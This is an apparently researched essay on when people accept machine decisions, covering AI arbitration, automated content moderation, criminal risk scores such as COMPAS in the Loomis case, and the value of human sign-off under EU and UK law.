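Uptake may well be low, because both sides have to agree. In Bambauer and Risch's survey, 38% chose an algorithm when it was no faster or cheaper than a human, and 66% did when it was both. If two opposing parties chose independently at those rates, both would agree in about 14% of disputes in the first case and 44% in the second. Construction companies may be keener than survey respondents, but the two sides of a dispute do not choose independently. A party that owes money and benefits from delay has a reason to refuse whatever its opponent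 wants.

### What consent changes

Vos thinks consent makes the decisive legal difference. Parties to an arbitration can already choose their procedure and the law that applies to them, so he sees no great problem in letting them choose a machine. He considers it a different matter to impose one on people who have a constitutional claim to a human judge. But Justice N. V. Anjaria of India's Supreme Court told an arbitration conference in September that AI could not be the decision-maker in arbitration or any other judicial process (IANS's *AI can assist justice delivery, but cannot be decision-maker* (2026)).

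A Quebec case shows the other side of Vos's argument. The Tribune's *AI's use in legal decisions poses major risks* reports that in April 2026 the province's Superior Court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on precedents that did not exist, probably invented by AI. The judge held that an arbitrator could not delegate the decision to anyone else, let alone a language model. The parties had appointed a person, so that person had to decide. The invented precedents might have been enough to annul the award anyway, so the case is weaker evidence about consent than it first appears.

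Requiring both parties' consent also keeps out people who would object to an automated arbitration service, so the service can seem well accepted even if most of the public dislikes the idea. Courts hear cases involving people who never agreed to take part, so success in arbitration is not good evidence that courts could do the same.

People also sometimes consent without making a real choice. Vos notes that about 60 million disputes a year go to eBay for a final decision within 24 hours, and doubts that humans make those decisions. People accept this partly because the sums are small and partly because it comes with using the site. The camera buyer in Chen and colleagues' story had likewise agreed to arbitration through the seller's terms of purchase. His case got the lowest fairness ratings of the three, whether a human or an algorithm decided it. People may have disliked the dispute, the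 seller or private arbitration in general, but agreeing to the small print did not make the procedure seem fair. If companies start to write AI arbitration into their standard contracts, as Vos expects, they can't count on the goodwill that a genuine choice might earn.

Criminal defendants can also consent to give up a trial by pleading guilty, and most people convicted in American courts do. The UK's Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 went further and provided for automatic online conviction. A person accused of certain minor offences can plead guilty on a website and agree to a fixed penalty, and no magistrate considers the case. Even Fuller might not have objected, because the defendant has admitted the offence and the law sets the fine, which leaves nothing to argue about. In a speech in February, Vos raised the harder question of when people should be able to consent to a machine deciding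 something they still dispute (New Law Journal's *Sir Geoffrey Vos on justice in the machine age* (2026)).

People also consent before they know the result, and may want a human only once they have lost, as Bambauer and Risch's unpaid workers did. Vos adds that a machine can decide in seconds, but people take days or months to come to terms with losing. A company that agreed to a quick award may still feel, on receiving it, that nobody had time to consider its case.

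## When there are too many decisions for people to make: content moderation

Courts with too many cases make people wait, but a social media platform has to moderate posts quickly because most of the people who will ever see a post see it within a few days. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), people produced hundreds of billions of posts and other items on Facebook and Instagram in three months. Even 200 billion, about the least that phrase can mean, would be 2.2 billion a day. A moderator who spent ten seconds on each would get through 2,880 in an eight-hour shift, so checking everything would take about 750,000 moderators working every day.

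Acceptance by necessity means an institution uses a machine because no human process could handle the volume, and the people affected put up with its decisions without believing it has the right to make them. Users agreed to the platform's rules when they signed up, but only as people agree to any small print. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, treat it as settled that people alone can't moderate very large platforms. Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, agrees but blames Meta for choosing to grow that large and leaving everyone else "stuck with absorbing its moderation decisions".

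### How a machine removes a post

The oldest method is matching. Once moderators have identified a picture as child abuse or terrorist propaganda, software reduces it to a short string of bits, called a hash, and compares the hash of every new upload with a list of known ones. PDQ, a matching system that Meta has made public, produces a 256-bit hash for each picture and treats two pictures as the same if their hashes differ by no more than about 30 bits, so shrinking or resaving a picture doesn't hide it. People can check a match almost as easily as a line call. But a news report that includes a clip of propaganda also matches.

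Classifiers deal with material that nobody has seen before. Engineers train a classifier on posts that people have labelled as breaking a rule or not, and it gives each new post a score between 0 and 1. The company chooses a threshold, and the software removes anything that scores above it. Many platforms send posts that score just below the threshold to human reviewers.

Platforms are now moving to language models, which check a post against the text of the policy. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* notes that older classifiers struggle with satire and changing slang, which language models should handle better. A company can also change a rule for a language model by rewriting a paragraph, whereas a classifier might need thousands of newly labelled examples. According to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, Meta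 also trained its models on reviewers' past decisions on appeals, so the models learned the rules partly as people had applied them. Baseball faced the same choice between the written strike zone and the one umpires called.

### What a 1% error rate means

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to submit a record to a public database each time they restrict a user's content or account. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) counts 630 million records from eight platforms for the second half of 2025, or 3.4 million a day. If 1% of those decisions were wrong, the platforms made 34,000 mistakes a day in the EU alone, a rate of 12.5 million a year.

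A classifier that errs on 1% of posts can still be wrong in most of its removals. Suppose a platform receives 100 million posts a day and 500,000 of them break its rules. If its classifier is correct on 99% of the bad posts and 99% of the harmless ones, it removes 495,000 bad posts and 995,000 harmless ones. About two-thirds of its removals are wrong, because there are 199 harmless posts for every bad one.

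Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of moderation. In this example, a system that removed nothing would be 99.5% accurate. Precision, the share of removals that were right, and recall, the share of violations that the system caught, are more informative. Facebook reported 100% accuracy for its automated moderation in the EU, but 96% precision and 52% recall. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for users' posts, which is so low that the company may have calculated it differently from the others.

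Raising the threshold for removal reduces wrongful removals but increases missed violations. The table shows results for a hypothetical classifier on the same 100 million posts, with the last row set to match Facebook's precision and recall.

| Threshold | Violations removed | Violations missed | Harmless posts removed | Share of removals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 450,000 | 50,000 | 450,000 | 50% |
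| 0.80 | 360,000 | 140,000 | 90,000 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 260,000 | 240,000 | 11,000 | 4% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.80 catches 100,000 more violations and removes 79,000 more harmless posts. Most people would probably accept that trade-off if the violations were terrorist recruitment, but not if they were rude remarks. A better classifier would improve the results at every threshold, but someone would still have to choose which threshold to use.

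Meta made such a choice in January 2025, when it began to concentrate its automated enforcement on illegal content and the most serious violations. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by half, and by the next quarter the company put the fall at more than 75%. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that bullying increased and that violent and graphic material rose from 0.06–0.07% of what people viewed on Facebook to 0.09%, or two or three more views in every 10,000. Meta considered the reduction in mistakes worth these increases.

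Later changes are harder to interpret. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts violent content on Facebook at 0.20–0.21% of views in the second quarter of 2026 and attributes the latest rise to world events. But Meta attributed much of an earlier rise to its 2025 retraining of the reviewers who label its samples. The figure depends on these reviewers because nobody can measure how graphic a video is the way they can measure where a ball bounced.

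Mistakes also come in batches, as they did at Wimbledon. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug that briefly more than doubled wrongful removals in late 2025.

### How much is automated, and how appeals turn out

Outsiders can't tell exactly how much moderation is automated, because the platforms' accounts conflict. Trujillo and colleagues found that TikTok marked 91% of its database records as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their separate transparency reports but marked none of their database records as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its records as manual but also reported handling the posts on the day they appeared, a combination the researchers consider implausible.

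The trend toward automation is clearer at Meta. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that language models took over about half of the company's human review requests in 2025, and that Meta planned to pass 90% for some kinds of content by the end of 2026. For the first half of 2026, Meta put its global precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one removal in eleven or twelve was wrong by its own standards.

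Users often win when they appeal. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. As with challenged pitches and refused insurance claims, that share overstates the general error rate, and it leaves out users who gave up.

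The appeals come to about 226,000 a day over two years. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each would finish 96 in a shift, so about 2,400 people on duty each day could have reviewed them all. The true number would be higher, because the work involves 24 official languages and more people would appeal if they expected a person to read their appeal. Still, the largest companies in the world could afford to employ that many reviewers. Volume explains why machines search for bad posts and make the first decision, but it doesn't explain why someone who has lost an account can't reach a person.

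### Contractors, algorithms, experts and juries

Having people decide may not make moderation seem more legitimate, because that depends on who the people are. For *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022), Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues collected 58 real Facebook posts that might break the rules on inciting violence, hate speech or misinformation. They asked 56 people whether each post should be removed, then chose nine posts, nearly all of them the ones that divided opinion most.

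In the main experiment, 93 American Facebook users each saw four decisions, one attributed to a paid contractor, one to an algorithm, one to a panel of experts and one to a jury of ordinary users. The researchers randomly chose the post and the outcome (removed or left up) for each. Participants rated their agreement with five statements on a scale of 1 to 5, for example that the decider could be trusted and that it should have authority over such decisions. The total score could therefore vary by 20 points. At the end, participants compared all four deciders. The first column of figures comes from the paper's regression results.

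| Decider | Rating relative to the average | Chosen as most / least trustworthy | Chosen as most / least impartial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | +1.14 | 41% / 9% | 28% / 8% |
| Paid contractor | +0.09 | 14% / 35% | 9% / 46% |
| User jury | −0.55 | 28% / 27% | 18% / 36% |
| Algorithm | −0.68 | 30% / 34% | 51% / 13% |

The expert panel scored 1.81 points above the algorithm and 1.68 above the jury. The other differences could be due to chance, including the contractor's small lead over the algorithm. About half the participants thought the algorithm was the most impartial of the four, but it did not get a high rating. Half of those who trusted it least said it lacked human understanding. Even among those who trusted it most, support was often conditional, for example on its makers having built it fairly.

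Agreement with the decision mattered much more than who made it. The gap between people who strongly disagreed with an outcome and people who strongly agreed was about 7.4 points, four times the gap between the panel and the algorithm. The outcomes were random, so the same panel gained or lost authority depending on which outcome a participant saw. The posts were chosen to be divisive, which probably made this effect larger than it would be for spam, which few people defend. The sample was also small, and because the participants were bystanders, the study didn't measure how people feel about losing their own posts.

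*Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators* (Martel, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, found much the same ranking. It surveyed a nationally representative sample of 3,000 Americans about who should judge whether content is harmfully misleading. Participants considered panels of experts more legitimate than juries of laypeople or a computer algorithm. Republicans rated experts lower than Democrats did, but still above a basic jury. Juries were rated about as legitimate as experts when they were large and politically balanced, with knowledgeable members who discussed each case. Neither study included a language model that could explain its decision.

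### Boards, appeals bodies and Community Notes

A panel of experts can't decide millions of cases a day, so Meta's Oversight Board decides a few and tries to influence the rest. The company must carry out the board's ruling on a particular post but may decline its wider recommendations. Meta had responded to 326 of these by the end of 2025, and says it is implementing 80% of them or exploring whether it can, so the 80% may include some that it never adopts.

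Until 2026 the board could reverse the removal of a post but not the loss of an account. In *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* (McConnell), a board member describes constantly hearing from users who can't see why Meta disabled their accounts and are "desperate to find a human being". In its first account case, in June 2026, the board upheld Meta's ban of an Instagram user who had threatened a journalist and had more than 70,000 followers. But it criticised Meta's penalties as confusing, and asked platforms to tell users whether AI was involved and to let them give written reasons for an appeal. The case was a pilot, so the board still can't routinely take account cases.

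European law requires platforms to give users "a clear and specific statement of reasons", including whether they used automated means, according to *Record Sufficiency* (2026). In practice, *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) finds that most of the records platforms submit merely cite a breach of their terms, so a user may learn only that the post broke the rules. American lenders, by contrast, have to name the factor that counted against an applicant.

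Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, of which about 12,400 were eligible, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It disagreed with the platform in 59% of the nearly 3,000 cases where it could review the content. In another 7,378 cases, 72% of its decisions, the platform never sent the content, so the centre found for the user by default. Its rulings don't bind the platforms, which don't consistently report whether they have carried them out, so a user may win and see no change. The centre also handles a tiny share of potential disputes, as platforms make more than a billion decisions a year in the EU.

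Community Notes seeks legitimacy through agreement among users. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its American programme of independent fact-checking and let users write notes adding context to misleading posts, as X already did. Other users rate each note, and an algorithm publishes it only if enough people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

X's version treats a rating as the sum of four things: the average of all ratings, how generous the rater is, how helpful the note is, and the product of two numbers that place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. When the rater and the note are on the same side, the product is positive, so approval that comes only from shared politics is counted there instead of as helpfulness. If one side rates a note 1 and the other rates it 0, its average is 0.5 but its helpfulness score is close to zero. A note that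 both sides rate highly gets a high helpfulness score. The algorithm uses these scores to choose which notes appear, without checking whether the notes are true.

Waiting for opponents to agree takes time, and on many subjects they never do. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* warns that delays and the small number of published notes raise serious doubts about whether the system can deal with harmful misinformation, and advises Meta not to introduce notes in countries at war. VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation* cites a finding by the think tank Demos that X's notes failed to contain the spread of the false claims behind the British riots of 2024, partly because users rarely saw the notes. Community Notes may avoid some resentment by leaving the most divisive posts alone, but a platform that wants to remove threats of violence can't wait for a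 consensus.

### The machine, the rule or the company

Some users object to automated moderation. In Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal*, one person who lost an account over short clips from a live cultural event asks for guaranteed human review of permanent bans, arguing that automated systems can't judge context. Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, relays a Guardian report in which Meta employees similarly say that AI systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and that "skeleton teams" are left to correct them. Meta replied that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations.

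Both accounts could be true. If reviewers wrongly removed 10 posts in every 100 they took down, a 13% improvement would bring that to 8.7. Results could also have worsened in some languages even if the average across all languages improved. The comparison would be more useful if Meta published the results by language and type of rule.

Replacing automated moderation with contractors would probably not satisfy the public, though. Participants in Pan and colleagues' study rated the two about equally, and about a quarter suspected contractors of carrying out the platform's agenda.

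Many content moderation disputes concern the rule or how strictly the platform applies it, whereas tennis players don't disagree about the rule for line calls. In 39% of the eligible cases at Appeals Centre Europe, users complained that the platform had left something up, and the centre sided with the user in 63% of those it could review. Other users wanted fewer removals, so no threshold would satisfy both groups.

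It is harder to separate the company from the rules, because the company writes them. The European Commission reports that 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms, and the rest concerned content reported as illegal. Meta could therefore change what counted as a violation in January 2025 without asking anyone. This supports Abiri's argument that better moderation can't justify a few firms setting the terms of public speech. But in Pan and colleagues' study, only 8% of the people who thought the expert panel most impartial mentioned its independence from the platform, while more mentioned its training. Users may care less than the platforms' critics do about who holds the power, though losing an account may change that.

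People who lose an account mostly want to know why and to have someone hear their side. Language models make this easier, since they can read a written appeal from every banned user. In March, Meta launched an AI assistant that helps users see why a post was removed and how to appeal, and the company promised that people would keep a key role in appeals against account bans (Meta, 2026). Yet by the end of that month, platforms had sent Appeals Centre Europe the content it needed for a ruling in fewer than 150 of the more than 5,000 eligible disputes over suspended accounts.

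## What a human signature on a machine's decision adds

Users who lose an account often want a person to look at their case, and institutions that automate serious decisions usually promise human review, most often as a sign-off. The signer may catch the machine's mistakes, and their name gives the person affected someone to hold responsible. It may also make the decision look more legitimate, even if the signer did nothing. An institution can get some of these benefits without the others. Cigna's refusals looked like medical judgments because a doctor had signed them, but an average of 1.2 seconds per case is too short to catch a mistake.

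### Risk scores and the Loomis case

An American judge deciding on bail or a sentence may see a risk score, which estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again. Most of these tools are closer to early credit scorecards than to modern AI. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes the Public Safety Assessment, which dozens of jurisdictions use for bail. It uses the defendant's age and eight facts about criminal history to score the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6, and adds a flag for violence. Each jurisdiction has its own table for turning the scores into a recommendation, such as release without bail.

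The scores are only moderately accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, cite a review of six bail tools with an "area under the curve" of 0.64 to 0.73. This means that if one defendant who went on to offend or miss court and one who did not were picked at random, the tools would give the first a higher score 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A judge reviewing one file at a time can't see some of a tool's errors, because they show up only across many cases. Suppose that 50 of every 100 defendants in group A will reoffend, and 20 of every 100 in group B. A tool flags 50 people in group A, of whom 30 reoffend, and 20 people in group B, of whom 12 reoffend. A flag is right 60% of the time in both groups. But the tool has wrongly flagged 20 of the 50 people in group A who did not reoffend (40%), and only 8 of the 80 in group B (10%). In 2016 ProPublica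 reported a similar gap between Black and white defendants in Florida who were scored by a tool called COMPAS. COMPAS also produced the scores in the best-known American case on the subject, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge received a report that included COMPAS scores, which put Loomis at high risk on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision.

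Loomis objected that he couldn't challenge a formula that its maker kept as a trade secret, that a score based on groups denied him an individual sentence, and that the tool took account of his sex. The court rejected all three arguments. Loomis could see and dispute the answers about his record that the tool used, but not how the tool weighed them. The court accepted the use of sex because it made the predictions more accurate. American lenders, by contrast, can't score an applicant's sex, even if it would help predict repayment.

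But the court limited what judges can do with the scores. They may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every report containing COMPAS scores must also warn the judge that:

- the formula is secret;
- the scores describe groups, not individuals;
- some studies have questioned how the tool treats minorities;
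- nobody has validated it on Wisconsin's population;
- its makers did not design it for sentencing.

A judge learns from these warnings that scores can be wrong, but not which ones are. The report on Loomis already stated that the scores were not meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison, yet the judge cited them when refusing probation. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence partly because the judge later said it would have been exactly the same without the scores. Nobody could check that claim, and a judge defending a sentence had little reason to say otherwise.

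Under the ruling, the score adds nothing if the other reasons fully determine the sentence. But those reasons usually support a range of sentences, in this case anything up to seventeen and a half years. The score could push a judge towards the top of that range without the judge mentioning the score.

### What judges do with the scores

Most evidence suggests judges don't follow the scores very closely. In 2011 Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory for bail and began recommending release without money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, in a brief for the American Constitution Society (2018), calculate that the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendation. It rose by four, from 63% to 67%. The median judge overruled the recommendation about two-thirds of the time.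 The Intercept (2020) reports that more than half of the initial improvement had disappeared by the start of 2016.

The sociologists Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin observed staff using predictive tools in a police department and a criminal court. Staff in both places feared losing their skills and coming under closer supervision, so they resisted by dragging their feet and obscuring the data the tools relied on. Brayne and Christin concluded that the tools moved discretion to less visible parts of the organisation. Riley (2024), who interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work across eight jurisdictions, adds that the officers who prepare the scores can also override them, so a judge who follows a score may be following another person's judgment.

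We can't tell from Kentucky's figures whether the judges were wrong to overrule the tool, because nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that got around part of this problem. Staff gave the judge the Public Safety Assessment only when the case number ended in an even digit. This made the two sets of defendants alike on average, so the same share of each would have offended if released. If the judge required cash bail equally often in both sets, and the released defendants offended equally often, then the number of needless bail orders must have been equal too, whatever that share was.

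Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases from the trial in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). The judge required cash bail in about 25% of cases with or without the assessment. When the judge saw it, decisions matched the tool's recommendation slightly more often (76% of the time instead of 70%), but the rate of mistakes did not change. The judge's resistance was useful, because following the tool every time would have been worse for predicting missed court dates and violent crime, mostly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble.

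The same assessment was more lenient than the judges in four Utah counties, where they decide on bail from the paperwork, without a hearing. The tool recommended release in about two-thirds of cases. Judges who had not seen the recommendation required cash bail in 80% of those cases, and judges who had seen it did so in 72%. Imai and colleagues found that the more weight they gave to the harm of needless bail, the better the decisions made with the tool looked. In Wisconsin, the tool was harsher than the judge. The two places may differ because each has its own table for turning scores into recommendations.

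Slobogin (2023) argues in *Presumptive Use of Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* that well-validated tools should usually determine pretrial decisions, because they are likely to be more accurate than judges and would reduce detention. His position is easier to defend in Utah than in Dane County. Some judges do better than the algorithm when they overrule it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges in which the judges who outperformed the algorithm paid attention to aggravating circumstances and violent charges. The others tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, though an address is a weak predictor of behavior.

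### Automation bias

Lawyers often worry about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice when other information should also count. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found little sign of it among judges, and the influence of the tools' scores has tended to fade with time. But they reviewed research on only a few tools, nearly all of it American.

Doctors seem more likely than judges to defer to a machine. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions they thought came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong, compared with 82% and 46% for the most experienced. A radiologist has good reason to think such software is usually right, while a judge may doubt a risk score, has other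 information about the defendant and is used to deciding alone.

Human review can also make a good machine's decisions worse. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana et al., 2026) cites a review of more than a hundred studies in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help when the person was more accurate than the AI and hurt when the AI was more accurate. On a yes-or-no question, overruling the machine improves results only if the person is right in more than half of the disagreements, which gets harder as the machine improves. The case for sign-off as a way to correct errors is therefore getting weaker for tasks that AI does well, but it remains stronger where the person knows something the machine doesn't, like the broken leg in Meehl's example.

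### California's vote

In 2018 California passed a law to replace cash bail with risk assessment. Local officials would have released most people rated low risk, while judges would have decided whether to hold those rated high risk. The bail bond industry, which the law would have put out of business, collected enough signatures to force a referendum. In November 2020 about 56% of voters rejected the law.

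Voters rejected the law even though it kept a judge in charge of the harshest decisions. But the vote is weak evidence of public opinion on risk scores, since a voter could have wanted to keep cash bail without having any view on the scores. Some civil rights groups that disliked cash bail also opposed the law. They argued that scores based on arrest records would repeat the racial bias in those records, and that the law would give judges more power to detain people before trial. A judge's signature would not have reassured those groups, because they distrusted the judges as well.

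### When a score counts as the decision

European law makes a human's involvement especially valuable to companies. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability*. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, except those that a contract requires, that legislation authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. When a company relies on a contract or on consent, it must still let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

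Article 22 applies only to decisions that are "solely" automated, which gives companies a reason to add a person. If an employee approves each refusal, the company can say that the article doesn't apply. Wilson and colleagues point out that people affected by such decisions may then learn very little about how the company reached them.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on whether a credit score can count as an automated decision when a bank decides on the loan. A German bank had refused someone a loan after getting a poor score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and SCHUFA gave the score and a general outline of its method but kept the weights secret. It argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on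 it. Otherwise, the bureau would have no duty to explain the score, and the bank would be unable to because it did not know the formula.

In both the Loomis case and the German case, a secret formula produced a score and a person formally made the decision. The Wisconsin court accepted the score because the judge had reasons of his own, while the European court asked how much the score had influenced the result. Under the European test, a score would count as an automated decision if a bank refused nearly everyone who scored low, even if employees signed the letters. The recommendations given to Kentucky's judges would not, because the judges overrule them so often. The test is harder to apply to a lender that weighs the score along with income and savings, and the court did not say how strong the influence must be.

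In February 2025 the same court ruled in an Austrian case that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person's data, in terms the person can understand. If the company claims a trade secret, a regulator or court must see the information and weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows more automated decisions than the old law, but it treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement".

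Regulators have tried to define meaningful human involvement. EDPS (2025), the data protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions, says that it must be active and improve the quality of decisions, rather than be symbolic. The EU's AI Act goes further for high-risk systems. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), it requires that people can interpret, disregard and reverse a system's outputs, and that they stay alert to automation bias. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the Act's high-risk duties until at least December 2027. Even once they apply, a company can give reviewers an override button and training much more easily than it can make them use their own judgment.

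### A brief review is enough for most people

The public seems to care much less than regulators do about how thorough the review is. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 7,651 participants, following the "robot court" experiments of 2022. Participants rated the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who had reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say. As in the earlier experiments, people rated the algorithm as less fair than the human. The gap disappeared when a human reviewed the recommendation, even minimally.

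According to an earlier version of the research, summarised by ACLE (2025), some participants read that the judge's review was thorough and others that it was brief. A brief review was enough to close the gap completely. Another experiment, in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026), also found that people saw decisions by a human and an AI together much as they saw human ones. It had only 264 participants and could easily have missed a small difference, so the larger study is better evidence.

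This effect is much stronger than that of the team's 2022 remedies, a hearing and an interpretable decision, which cost a court more to provide. Parties who use the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator may therefore accept its awards mainly because a person issues them, regardless of what that person changes. But participants in experiments like these are bystanders who read a short story. Someone who lost their own case and learned that a judge spent a minute on it might be less forgiving.

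The effect was complete among White and conservative participants and only partial among Black liberals. The earlier version also reported that Black participants already saw a smaller gap between human and robot courts. One explanation for both results is that people who expect human judges to be unfair see less benefit in involving one. Some evidence from Kentucky supports that expectation. The Intercept cites a 2019 study in which judges were more likely to overrule a moderate risk score and set cash bail when the defendant was Black. Stevenson told the site that judges treated "moderate risk" as low risk for White defendants and as a sign of higher risk for Black ones. However, the subgroup results are based on fewer people than the main finding, and the experiments did not measure whether participants' own experience of courts explained their answers.

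### Human-washing and the accountable signer

If a minimal review satisfies most people, an institution can make a bad system look fair with very little effort, which makes human-washing tempting. Wilson and colleagues use that term for any talk of a "human in the loop" that puts a system in a flattering light, including but not limited to the use of nominal reviewers. To test for it, they ask what effect the person has on the decision and whether anyone has evidence of that effect. If the person has no evident effect, they consider the claim probable human-washing.

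Lawmakers can unintentionally encourage human-washing. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a trap in which policymakers respond to an algorithm's weaknesses by adding a person, assuming that the person's strengths will make up for them. But a tired employee who reviews forty files an hour has few of the strengths lawmakers had in mind.

Defenders of human sign-off can reply that a reviewer may matter even if they rarely overrule the machine. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) argues that someone who bears the consequences of mistakes has an incentive to minimise them. A doctor who could lose their licence might insist on seeing test results before agreeing to use a program, and might refuse to sign if the program got worse. The number of overruled decisions would not reflect either effect.

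Kentucky offers a partial test of this reply. Before June 2011, judges there saw each defendant's risk level. That month they also began to receive a recommendation against money bail, but only for defendants at low or moderate risk. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared these defendants with those at high risk, before and after the change. The share of cases without money bail rose by 10 to 15 percentage points, an increase of about 50%. If judges cared only about information, their decisions should not have changed, because the predictions stayed the same. The release rate rose less, probably because many defendants had previously paid bail and gone home.

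Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges from blame. A judge who releases someone who then commits a violent crime may face public anger, while few people hear about a defendant who stayed in jail needlessly. After 2011 a judge could point out that the state had recommended release. The evidence fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since judges might also have taken the recommendation as a sign of what the legislature wanted.

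If Albright is right, accountability changes what signers do, as the reply predicts, but it doesn't necessarily make them check the machine more carefully. It gives them a reason to avoid blame, often most safely by agreeing with the recommendation. In Kentucky this made judges more lenient, which probably spared some people an unnecessary stay in jail. At an insurance company whose program recommends refusing a claim, the same incentive would make a doctor more likely to sign the refusal. Accountability would improve checking only if signers expected to be blamed for wrongly agreeing with the machine as much as for wrongly overruling it.

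How often a reviewer overrules a machine doesn't show whether the review is careful. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 recommendations and 20 are wrong. A perfect reviewer overrules those 20, or 2% of the total. A reviewer who rejects 20 at random overrules the machine at the same rate but catches fewer than one error on average. An institution can test its reviewers by mixing in recommendations it knows are wrong and counting how many they catch. Airports test security staff this way, by projecting images of weapons onto the X-rays of real bags. A bank or court could publish the results of a similar test to support a claim that its reviewers are more than a formality.

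Reviewers can also be victims of human-washing. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns that these arrangements can fail in ways often outside the reviewer's control, and argues that the law should avoid making the reviewer a scapegoat. A reviewer who cannot see the formula or spend more than a minute on each case has little power to prevent a mistake, but still has to sign the decision. Suing the signer also does not correct an error that the machine repeats in thousands of other files.

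An institution can take responsibility without asking an individual to sign, as the company behind IDx-DR does for its eye screening. The company also sees the errors from every clinic and can correct the software, which a doctor signing one result at a time can't do.

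## Testing the factors on cases outside the five fields

Nine conditions seem to help people accept a machine's decision. The last is that someone is answerable for its errors, as the company behind IDx-DR is. The table scores a typical decision in each field, with 2 for a condition that holds, 1 for one that partly holds and 0 for one that doesn't. The first seven conditions mostly affect whether the people being judged tolerate the machine, and the last two mostly affect whether an institution can install it and wants to.

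| Condition | Tennis line call | Consumer loan | Medical diagnosis | Criminal sentence | Removed post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable answer | 2, a camera can confirm it | 1, refused applicants never get to repay | 1, often clear only later | 0, no correct sentence exists | 1, only for copies of known images |
| Rule survives exact application | 2, in or out | 2, lenders set their own cutoff | 2, nobody wants a lenient diagnosis | 0, judges weigh circumstances | 0, satire and news get caught |
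| Little call for personal treatment | 2, all balls are alike | 1, some applicants have unusual histories | 0, patients feel unique | 0, defendants want individual sentences | 0, context matters |
| Distrust of the human alternative | 1, umpires' errors feel personal | 2, loan officers could be prejudiced | 0, patients mostly trust doctors | 1, some groups distrust judges | 1, users suspect contractors |
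| Hearing and reasons, or no need for them | 2, the reason is obvious | 1, reasons but no hearing | 1, a doctor usually explains | 0, defendants expect both | 0, vague reasons and little chance to reply |
| Consent | 1, players enter but can't choose | 1, borrowers can rarely avoid scores | 1, patients may not know | 0, none | 1, only in the small print |
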